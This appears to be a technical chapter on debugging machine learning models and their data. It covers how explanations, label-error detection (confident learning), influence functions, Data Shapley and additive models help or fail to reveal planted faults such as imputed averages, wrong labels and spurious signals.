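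The idea has a basis in information theory. Let $P$ be the distribution of explanations from faulty networks and $Q$ the distribution from sound ones. With equal numbers of each, the lowest average loss that any classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

$$1 - D_{JS}(P, Q)$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is 0 if the distributions are the same, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty, and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were not good enough to estimate this limit reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues report plain accuracy instead.

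The networks had to recognise simple shapes, flat ones in the dSprites dataset and solid ones in 3dshapes. The planted signals were a small square, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The table gives the range of scores across the three signals.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
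| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All of these results are better than guessing. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of images that lacked the signal and belonged to a class unconnected with it. Cardozo and colleagues write that a person would see no obvious sign of the fault in such maps.

This result shows that the explanations contain some information, but it doesn't give the engineer a way to find an unknown fault. Each classifier learned from labelled explanations of networks with the same signal it later had to detect. An engineer who could assemble 70 faulty networks and 70 sound ones would already know what the fault was. A classifier trained on squares might not recognise a stripe. The classifiers may also have picked up other side effects of training the two groups of networks differently, which might not occur in a real model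 with the same fault.

Cardozo and colleagues also object to the similarity measures in the earlier study. They created ideal heat maps and heat maps of pure noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. On the team's own measure, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. But Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images. The two teams may have scaled or calculated the known-signal measure differently. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, small differences in these similarity scores deserve little weight.

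### Faults in a table of data

Image experiments reveal little about mistyped ages or duplicated categories. The best-known test of those faults is in *Interpreting Interpretability*, by Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020). They first interviewed six data scientists about problems they met at work, then planted several of those problems in the kind of 1994 census data that Patel later used. The models again predicted who had a high income.

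Eleven people from a large technology company, all with some machine learning experience, took part. Six used an interpretable additive model, which represents each input's effect as a separate curve. The other five used SHAP to explain LightGBM, a model made of many decision trees. Both models were about 90% accurate. The researchers asked directly about each affected input, for example how age was related to income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further.

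| Planted fault | People who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Age replaced by 38, the average, for 10% of people with high incomes | 4 |
| Education entered twice, in words and as a number | 3 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One employer recorded under three names, such as "Federal Worker" and "Federal Employee" | 1 |

Each of the 11 participants had four faults to notice, and together they noticed 11 out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. They did much better on two questions that required general judgement. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

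The age fault was large. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 250 have high incomes and 25 are really 38 years old. If 8 of those 25 have high incomes, the true rate at that age is 32%. The fault records another 25 high earners as 38, which raises the rate to 33 out of 50, or 66%. Age 38 became a marker for a high income because only high earners had missing ages, and the gaps were filled with the average. In other cases, filling gaps with the average can make an input look unimportant. Here, the charts showed a spike at 38.

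One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart was accurate and the participant read it correctly, but treated the spike as a discovery about income and did not consider that the data might be wrong. This participant was using the additive model, so a readable model did not prevent the mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar with readable models of house prices.

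Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people who used machine learning. About half saw the real charts. For the others, the researchers rearranged the input names so that the least important ones appeared at the top. The people with false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests that they looked at the content. But few people in either group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and some made up reasons to fit the false charts. The false charts did not make people significantly less willing to deploy the model, and only 18% of all participants gave it a low rating for deployment.

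The people who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and the false charts lowered their confidence in the model more. This favours readable models, although the survey did not measure whether people repaired any data.

### The signal was there

The small study had no group without explanations and too few people to compare the tools. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested the missing ages again with a larger design. They created many versions of the census data, some with the fault and some without, and trained a model on each. A second program, which they call an agent, then learned to tell from the explanations whether a dataset had the fault. They also asked 80 crowd workers, 20 for each type of explanation, to judge whether datasets had the fault. The workers practised on 15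 datasets with feedback and then judged 15 more without it.

| Information supplied | Agent, 10 cases | Agent, 1,000 cases | Crowd workers, 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 84% | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 88% | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| Predictions only | 57% | 67% | 41% |

With 1,000 cases, SHAP and the additive model gave the agent all the information it needed. The workers, who saw 1,000 cases plotted as scatter plots, also did significantly better with these two methods than with LIME or the predictions alone. This is one of the clearest signs that an explanation can help people who are not data scientists find a data fault.

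If half the datasets had the fault, the workers could have reached their 67% by recognising the answer only a third of the time and guessing the rest. That third is close to the 4 in 11 people who noticed the fault in the earlier study, though the two tasks are too different for the match to mean much. The workers who saw only predictions did worse than guessing, perhaps because the practice rounds had taught them a false rule.

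The best method also depends on the question. LIME did poorly here, probably because its linear fit smooths over a spike only one year wide. But when Chen and colleagues asked workers whether raising a certain input would raise a model's output, they were right 69% of the time with LIME and 41% with SHAP. LIME's weight is a slope, so its sign directly shows whether the output would rise. A SHAP value depends on whether the person is above or below average on that input, so it can be negative even when raising the input would raise the output. An engineer who uses one explanation tool for every purpose will therefore miss some faults that another tool would show.

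### Why people miss what a program finds

The programs' most obvious advantage over the people in these experiments is that they learned from a large number of explanations, each labelled as coming from a faulty or a sound model. The crowd workers had 15 practice questions, and the data scientists had none. An engineer looking at a new model usually can't compare its explanations with and without the fault.

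The programs also had a narrower task, since they only had to check for one particular fault, whereas an engineer first has to think of the possible faults. The warned participants who used TCAV came closest to the programs' situation, because they knew there might be a spurious signal and had a chart naming it. They were the only group to reject the faulty dog classifier.

Many experiments also make faults easier to find by showing people only faulty cases. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* describes a collection of film reviews from which the researchers removed every negative example containing the word "movie". A language model trained on the rest learned to treat the word as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on test examples containing it fell to 47.5%. But fewer than 3.3% of the examples were affected, so its overall accuracy may have fallen by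 less than two percentage points. An engineer who reads explanations of 20 randomly chosen examples has at most a 49% chance of seeing the word, and would need to read about 90 to raise that chance to 95%.

Once people are looking at the right example, the fault is easy to see, because the explanation highlights "movie" as a strong positive word. They don't have to search for such an example when all the bird and dog pictures have the same two backgrounds, so results from those pictures may make explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

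Finally, people have to treat an oddity as a reason to check the data, but the data scientists often rationalised it instead. Some trusted the tools, even when they did not understand the numbers, because the tools were popular and publicly available. Better charts alone may not change this habit. Asking people to write down what they expect before they open the explanation might help, since a spike at age 38 is much harder to rationalise after predicting a smooth curve.

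### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In everyday use, people who see explanations are often trying to make a decision rather than find bugs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, studied this situation with hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients they also saw predictions from an AI model, which the researchers had deliberately biased in half of those cases. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

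The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how the predictions changed this, in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Adding explanations recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations may still help slightly, but clinicians who saw them were much less accurate than they had been on their own.

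According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that low bone density does not cause pneumonia, so a lack of medical knowledge probably does not explain why they were fooled. They may not have understood what the highlighted areas meant, or may have paid more attention to the prediction than to the picture beside it. The experiment used written cases, not real patients, and clinicians with more time or training might do better.

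A heat map may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad heat map. The additional gain with the heat map was not statistically significant.

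## Finding out which part is at fault

A reader who notices that an explanation looks odd still has to find the cause. It may lie in the record, the training data, the model or the explanation model. The reader's expectation may also be wrong, in which case nothing needs repair.

The record, the training data and the model can each be sound or faulty, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations, including the one with no fault. Adding an explanation model doubles this to 16, and each further component doubles it again. Real systems have components that few people would think to list. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) describes a program that reruns a system with different settings to find which ones cause poor results. In one example, it traced a learning algorithm's low scores to one version of a software library.

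If each component has its own test, four components need only four tests instead of 16. The difficulty comes from tests that involve several components at once, such as reading an explanation, which a fault in any of the four can change. The Dutch inspectors had a similar problem with OxRec, where one comparison covered the software faults and the data faults together. Two more runs, each with only one kind of fault, would have separated their effects.

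### An order for the checks

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort. The order is a judgement call, and an engineer with a strong suspicion may reasonably start with a later step.

1. Compare the record with its source, such as the court file or the patient's notes. If they match, the odd explanation does not come from a copying error. If they differ, correct the record and score the case again before doing anything else.
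2. Change the input in question and query the black box directly. If the output moves as the explanation implies, the black box does behave that way, and any remaining fault is in the training data or the model. If it moves differently, the explanation is wrong or the reader has misunderstood it.
3. Rerun the explanation with new random seeds, the numbers that start the software's random sampling. If the odd result comes and goes, sampling noise is producing it. If it stays, noise is an unlikely cause.
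4. Replace the background data with a clean sample from the right population. If the explanation changes while the prediction stays the same, the cause is in the background data.
5. Plant a known fault of the suspected kind in a copy of the system. If the explanation method misses it, a normal-looking explanation cannot rule out the real fault.
6. Correct the suspected data, retrain the model and compare. If the odd behaviour disappears, the data probably caused it. If it remains, the cause may be in the code or in data that nobody has corrected yet.

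Most of these steps need access to the system. An outsider such as Glenn Rodríguez can take only the first.

Direct queries also have limits, because they show what the black box does but not whether it should do it. Changing one input may describe a person who could not exist, so the engineer should keep the altered case realistic. To be comparable with a SHAP value, a query should replace the person's value with the background average instead of raising it a little.

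A planted fault is a useful test only if the model learns it and it resembles the suspected fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* recommends using faults that could occur naturally and checking that a model trained on the altered data does much worse on the original data. One earlier experiment inserted the word "text" into every favourable film review and "video" into every unfavourable one. The resulting sentences were ungrammatical, so people could spot the fault by reading the reviews, without using the model's explanations.

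The engineer should also run the method on copies without the fault, to count false alarms. Suppose the method gives a warning sign in 80% of the faulty copies and 30% of the sound ones, and the engineer thinks the real system is as likely as not to have the fault. If the method gives no sign on the real system, the probability of a fault falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.7} = 0.22$$

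A sign raises it to 0.73. Either result is informative, but neither settles the question.

Retraining needs a similar control, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. The engineer should therefore also retrain several times on the uncorrected data, to see whether the correction makes more difference than retraining alone.

The table lists some common symptoms.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Test that separates them |
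|---|---|---|
| A surprising value has a large share | Typing error; an unusual person | Compare the record with its source |
| An input that should matter has a share of zero | Software filled in a blank; the black box ignores the input; the person is average | Look for a blank in the raw record, then change the value and query the black box |
| An input pushes the score the wrong way | Faulty background data; a pattern learned from faulty training data; a misreading of the comparison | Query the black box over a range of values, then calculate the background average |
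| The explanation differs between runs | Too few altered copies; a small background sample | Use new seeds, then a larger background sample |
| An irrelevant input ranks high, and queries confirm its effect | Clustered wrong labels; a spurious signal; a real connection that nobody knew about | Check labels from the affected group, correct them and retrain |
| A chart has a spike at one value | A missing-value code or filled-in average; a real effect | Count the records with that value and find out where they came from |
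| Predictions are poor but the explanation looks sensible | The method cannot show this kind of fault; the explanation is unfaithful | Plant a fault of the suspected kind |

None of these tests checks whether the reader's expectation is right. That usually takes another person. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that people in different roles often made sense of a model by comparing their ideas of how it worked. For example, a doctor may know why an input that puzzles the engineer should matter, and the engineer may know that the input's value is a code. But their agreement doesn't prove them right, because they may share a mistaken belief.

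### The age attribution that changed sign

The faulty background data described earlier are a good test of the procedure. A linear risk score subtracts 0.05 for each year of age, but SHAP gives a 45-year-old's age a contribution of +0.71. The engineer does not know the formula and believes the average age in the data is about 40.

The record comes first. The person's birth certificate confirms that they are 45, which rules out a typing error in the age. The engineer then queries the black box with different ages and leaves everything else alone:

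| Age entered | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1.15 | −1.40 | −1.65 | −1.90 | −2.15 |

The score falls steadily with age. Being 45 instead of 40 lowers it by 0.25, whereas the explanation has age raising it by 0.71. The two can be reconciled only if the explanation is comparing this person with people who are much older. With a constant slope of −0.05, the average age $m$ in the background data must satisfy

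$$-0.05\,(45 - m) = 0.71$$

which gives an $m$ of about 59. The engineer looks at the background data, finds an average of 59.18, sorts the column and sees that 2% of the ages are 999.

New random seeds would not have exposed this fault. If the tool uses the whole background table, every run gives +0.71. Deleting the 999s changes the share to −0.25 but does not change the score, which confirms the cause. The engineer should still check whether the training table contains the same codes. In this example it doesn't contain them, so the model needs no retraining.

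The engineer found the faulty part mainly by querying the black box directly, which was easy because the score is linear. If the effect of age depended on other inputs, the engineer would have to repeat the queries for several people, and the background average would be harder to calculate. If the queries had shown the score rising with age, the explanation would have been right about the black box, and the engineer would have checked the training data next.

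### Automatic checks on the data

A rule that rejects ages above 120 would have caught the 999s before anyone looked at an explanation. In this kind of check, called data validation, the engineer supplies rules or statistics from past data, and the software raises an alarm when new data break a rule or look unusual. But a rule applied only to the training data would have missed this fault, because the raw table went only to the explanation tool.

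*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021) distinguishes hard errors from soft ones. A hard error, such as a data source that fails to load and leaves blanks, needs immediate attention. A soft error, such as a column with an unusual average, takes more tedious investigation, since many columns can deviate while only a few are harming the predictions. If a system checks 200 columns a day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the engineer will get two false alarms a day on average and may well start ignoring alarms. The data can also change because the world has changed, in which case there is no error to correct.

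Validation misses wrong values that look normal. If a 34-year-old's age is entered as 43, the value passes. A gap filled with the average also passes, because the average falls well within the accepted range. So does a wrong label, since "ill" and "healthy" are both valid entries.

If the original evidence still exists, someone can check the labels against it by hand. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the sample must include 299 labels to have a 95% chance. A sample can show that a problem exists, but finding every wrong label by hand requires checking them all. Several methods therefore try to rank the most suspicious examples first, so that people can start with those.

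### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding labels that conflict with a model's confident predictions. The method uses the recorded labels and each example's predicted probabilities, which must come from a model that was not trained on that example. Engineers usually get these probabilities by splitting the data into parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the others.

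The method first sets a threshold for each class. For class $j$, it is the average probability of $j$ among the $n_j$ examples that carry the label $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j} \sum_{x \text{ labelled } j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

An example labelled $i$ counts as a likely $j$ if its probability of $j$ is at least $t_j$. If it passes several thresholds, it is assigned to the class with the highest probability. For example, if the threshold for "dog" is 0.8, an image labelled "fox" with a 0.9 probability of being a dog is a suspected label error. Separate thresholds allow for models that are more confident about some classes than others. The output is a list of suspected errors and a table that estimates how often each class is mistaken for each of the others.

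Northcutt and colleagues planted errors in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 20% of the labels wrong, the method found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of its suspects were real ones. The results were less impressive on ordinary data. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten well-known datasets and showed each suspect, or a sample of them for the two largest datasets, to five crowd workers. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, 51% of the suspects were wrong, with large differences between datasets:

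| Dataset | Suspects checked | Confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 54% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% |

The gap on CIFAR-10 exists partly because real errors are much rarer than planted ones. When few labels are wrong, unusual but correct examples make up more of the list. One was a photograph labelled "airplane" that showed the view from the cockpit. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors confident learning flagged and those people recognised.

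Even so, the list saves a lot of work. On ImageNet, people had to check 5,440 images instead of 50,000 and found 2,916 wrong labels. That is a lower bound, because nobody checked the images that the method had not flagged.

Confident learning has a more serious weakness when errors cluster. The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable when people confuse leopards with jaguars, but it fails for an error at a single clinic. Take the earlier example of clinic B, which records half of its healthy patients as ill. With a black box that has learned these records, the thresholds come out at 0.52 for "ill" and 0.68 for "healthy". Every clinic B patient passes only the first, and everyone else passes only the second. This is the result for 1,000 patients:

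| Patients | Number | Suspects | Labels actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic B, recorded ill | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Clinic B, recorded healthy | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Other clinics, recorded ill | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Other clinics, recorded healthy | 400 | 0 | 0 |

All 300 suspects have correct labels, and the method misses all 200 errors. An engineer who "corrected" the suspects would make the data much worse. The example is extreme, since the model has the clinic as an input and fits the records perfectly. But an engineer who sorted the suspects by clinic would find every healthy patient from clinic B on the list and no healthy patient from anywhere else, which would be a good reason to look at clinic B's files.

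A more powerful model does not necessarily help. Northcutt and colleagues found in the study of ten datasets that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did. If the share of wrongly labelled test images in ImageNet rose by just 6%, the smaller ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels, but someone choosing between them by the original labels would pick ResNet-50.

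### Influence functions

Confident learning assesses each label without measuring its effect on predictions. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

The idea is to ask what would happen if the engineer removed a training example $z$ and retrained the model. Doing this for every example would take too long, so the method estimates the answer from the model as it stands. Let $L$ be the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on a case, $\hat\theta$ the trained parameters and $n$ the number of training examples. Then the loss on a test case $z_{\text{test}}$ changes by approximately

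$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

The gradient on the right measures how sensitive the loss on $z$ is to each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the average loss. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. The gradient on the left measures how much this change affects the loss on the test case. A positive result means that removing $z$ would make the prediction worse, so $z$ was helpful, while a negative result means that $z$ was harmful.

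The simplest possible model, one that predicts the average for everybody, shows how the approximation works. Suppose 49 people are 40 years old and a 50th has an age of 999, so the average is 59.18. With squared error as the loss, the method estimates that removing the 999 would lower the average by

$$\frac{999 - 59.18}{50} = 18.80$$

The true drop is 19.18. The estimate is slightly too small because it does not reflect that only 49 people would be left.

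The formula assumes that training has found the parameters with the lowest loss and that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. The user also needs the training data and the model's internal gradients.

Koh and Liang tested it on a spam filter trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped 10% of the labels at random and ranked the emails by how much each one influenced its own loss. They then simulated a person who checked the emails in that order and corrected any flipped label. This repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the emails the model fitted worst, and far fewer than checking at random. The test favoured the method because the errors were random, the simulated person never misjudged an email, and the filter was a logistic regression, which meets the formula's assumptions.

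A second experiment is closer to real debugging. Koh and Liang used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They removed 20 children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. They first looked at the coefficients of the model, another logistic regression. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger ones. They then picked a misclassified child and calculated the influence of every training example. The four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples.

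This is good evidence that tracing can find a data fault that a list of weights does not make obvious. But the researchers started from a child they knew the model had misclassified. An engineer who had not noticed the errors on children would have had no reason to trace that case.

*Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016) tested another tracing method, which also depends on visible errors, by planting errors in 10% of the labels. The method identified systematic errors accurately, but random errors barely increased the number of mistakes on new data, so the method had little to trace.

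A training example can have high influence without being faulty. When Koh and Liang traced a network's correct identification of a fish back to its training data, some of the most helpful images were correctly labelled dogs. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) defines a positive influence score as support for whatever the model predicted, so if the prediction is wrong, an example with a positive score has contributed to the mistake.

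### Influence estimates in deep networks

Deep networks break the formula's assumptions, because their loss has many low points and training often stops before reaching one. Koh and Liang found that the estimates still worked for a small network of about 2,600 parameters, where the correlation with the effects of actual retraining was 0.86. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison with larger networks. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, retrained without each in turn, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. These are the correlations for the test image that each network got most badly wrong:

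| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

ResNet50's correlation on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 for a test image of medium difficulty. Training settings also affected the correlation. On a tiny network, it fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when Basu and colleagues left out weight decay, a common penalty that keeps parameters small.

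On ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. But removing one image out of 1.2 million may hardly change a network, and other effects can easily hide the difference. When they trained the network for two more passes through all the data, without removing any examples, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The comparison with retraining is therefore unreliable at this scale, and a low correlation does not show how much of the error comes from the influence estimate. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures for validating the estimates.

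The correlations may also understate the method's value for debugging. An engineer who checks all 40 images needs the faulty ones to be among them, in any order, and the correlations do not measure whether they are. Basu and colleagues suggest estimating the influence of groups of examples in large models, which would suit faults that affect a whole clinic or data source.

### Shapley values for training examples

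The Shapley value can divide credit among training examples as well as inputs. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, treat the examples as the players and the accuracy of the trained model as the payoff. Let $V(S)$ be the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. The value of example $i$ in a training set $D$ of size $n$ is then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

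An example's value is the average improvement in performance from adding it to training sets of every size. The user supplies the training data, a learning algorithm and a measure of performance, usually accuracy on a test set. Examples with low or negative values are suspect.

An exact calculation would need a new model for every subset, which is possible only for tiny datasets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add the examples in random orders, record the improvement from each, and stop once further examples make little difference. In their tests on three datasets, this method found mislabelled examples with fewer inspections than leaving out one example at a time. For two of the three models, the leave-one-out method did about as well as inspecting examples at random. The amount of computation is still a problem for systems that collect data continually, because the values apply only to one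 fixed dataset, as *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) points out.

Data valuation can also apply to whole data sources. Ghorbani and Zou valued 22 British health centres by their contribution to predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham had a noticeably negative value. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but in Nottingham the ages of patients with and without the disease did not differ significantly. The negative value gives the engineer a reason to investigate, but the cause might be a data fault, an unusual group of patients or chance.

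Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that, without further assumptions, these values can be no better than guessing at predicting which of two sets of examples would train the better model. In their example, three data owners each have a value of one third. If each holds different data, any two of them give an accuracy of two thirds. The values are the same if the first two hold identical data covering two thirds of the cases and the third owner's data cover the rest, but then keeping the first and third gives perfect accuracy, while keeping the first two gives only two thirds.

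Wang and colleagues also explain why the method is better suited to finding wrong labels. If replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers the measured accuracy, every good example gets at least as high a value as every bad one. This condition can fail if clinic B's wrong labels are in the test set too, because training on more of them can then raise the measured accuracy, and the bad examples may get high values.

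### Tracing faults in large models

Researchers now apply these methods to language models, where the computation required is a major obstacle. *Traceprop* (2026) explains that attribution usually needs one or two extra passes through the training data after training, which often take more computation than the fine-tuning itself. Its approach avoids these passes by storing compressed versions of the gradients that training already calculates, but engineers have to set it up before they train the model.

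*Bergson* (2026), an open-source library of attribution methods, addresses two more practical problems. Many methods need unrealistic amounts of memory if engineers apply them naively, even to fine-tuning data. Some of the methods that agree best with leave-one-out retraining also have no open implementation, which makes them harder to check.

Many newer methods follow the training run step by step instead of examining only the finished model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that these methods have errors of their own. The attribution formula may not match the optimiser, data order or learning rate that the engineers used. Rounding and small variations in how graphics processors calculate add further errors that a better formula generally cannot remove. For one method, estimates were more accurate with lower learning rates and for examples seen near the end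 of training, so a fault that entered early may be harder to trace. According to the study, people have been using such methods without knowing how large the errors are.

*DebugLM* (2026) argues that attribution also becomes unstable when a language model goes through several stages of training with different data and goals. It instead trains the model to associate its outputs with tags that identify the source of the data. The model could get these tags wrong, since they are also learned.

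People can also manipulate the scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that research has rarely considered participants who deliberately change their attribution scores while keeping the model useful. An engineer who uses the scores to choose which supplier's data to inspect could miss a supplier that changed its score to hide faulty data.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging these methods by whether they improve decisions about training data. For debugging, the equivalent measure is the number of real faults an engineer finds for a given amount of checking, which the engineer can estimate by planting errors. Suppose an engineer flips 50 labels in a dataset of 10,000 and a tracing tool ranks 30 of them among its top 500 suspects. The tool has found 60% of the planted errors, whereas a random selection of 500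 would find about 5%. For the estimate to be reliable, the planted errors must resemble the suspected ones. Confident learning could find randomly flipped labels and still miss every wrong label from clinic B.

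## What debugging looks like when the model can be read

A readable model needs no second model to describe it, so an engineer can look for signs of bad data in the model itself. Additive models suit this work well, because they give each input its own curve and add up the heights of the curves to make a prediction:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the outcome, and $f_j(x_j)$ is the height of input $j$'s curve at this person's value. Anyone can plot the curves and see the actual calculation, so the explanation's fidelity to the model doesn't need to be measured.

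In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) used an Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that builds each curve from many small decision trees. Its curves can jump sharply from one value to the next. A smoother model would remove these jumps, which are useful for finding faults.

### Dips and gaps in a curve

One dataset covers patients in intensive care, and the model predicts which will die. One input, the P/F ratio, measures how well the lungs move oxygen into the blood. Predicted risk should fall as the ratio rises, and it mostly does, but it also drops suddenly at a ratio of about 323 and then climbs back.

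This happened because clinicians can pinch a patient's fingertip and, if the colour returns quickly, assume that the ratio is normal without measuring it. As a result, 60% of the patients had no recorded ratio, and the dataset filled the gaps with the average of the others, 323.6. This put a large group of patients with healthy lungs in the same range as patients with breathing problems.

Some invented death rates show the effect. Suppose that 5% of the unmeasured patients die, and that 15% die among those whose ratio really is about 323, who make up 1% of all patients. The death rate in the data at that value is then

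$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 0.15}{0.61} = 0.052$$

A patient with a measured ratio of 323 gets a predicted risk of about 5% instead of 15%. Overall accuracy hardly suffers, because the prediction is right for the much larger group of patients whose missing ratios were entered as 323. An engineer can't fix this by editing the curve, since any risk it assigned to 323 would be wrong for one of the two groups. The fix is to give missing values their own code, such as −1, and retrain the model.

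A second dataset, on pneumonia, had a fault that did allow editing. It contained no heart rates between 38 and 125, the range that includes every normal value. Staff had apparently recorded only abnormal heart rates, and the 91% of patients without a recorded one had a zero instead. The model's heart-rate curve was −0.04 at zero and +0.22 throughout the empty range. That gap of 0.26 in log-odds means that recording a patient's normal heart rate would raise their predicted odds of dying by about 30%.

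Chen and colleagues lowered the flat stretch to match the risk at zero, without retraining the model. They expect most other types of model to make the same mistake with these data. The mistake does no harm while hospitals keep leaving normal heart rates blank, but it becomes dangerous if they start recording them. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem. A chart of the recorded heart rates would also have shown the gap, but not its effect on the predictions.

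With dozens of inputs, few people will study every curve, so the researchers also built a detector for bad averages. The model divides each curve into narrow bins. If the bins have equal widths, the detector's measure for bin $k$ is proportional to

$$f_{k-1} - 2f_k + f_{k+1}$$

This measure is near zero where the curve is straight and large where it has a spike. For heights of 0.3, −0.4 and 0.3, it is 1.4. The detector marks roughly the most extreme 5% of all bins and flags an input if one of those bins contains the input's average. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in the intensive care data, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. One of the four had a spike so small that the researchers had missed it by eye.

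More advanced imputation left a fault that is harder to see. missForest did well in the tests by Vo and colleagues, but they had deleted values at random. Here the patients with missing ratios were mostly healthy, and their true ratios were probably near 1,000, but missForest gave them much lower values. This lowered the predicted risk of seriously ill patients over most of the range from 0 to 800, which looks less suspicious than a dip at one point. To expose the problem, the researchers added a large constant to every imputed value before training, so that they could compare separate curves for the imputed and measured patients.

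Engineers can also train an additive model to predict which values are missing, which can help explain why they are missing. In the intensive care data, such a model predicted almost perfectly which patients lacked a sodium result. The main predictor was whether the patient had a result for bilirubin, a substance that the liver processes. The level of bilirubin made no difference, because the blood panel that includes bilirubin always includes sodium.

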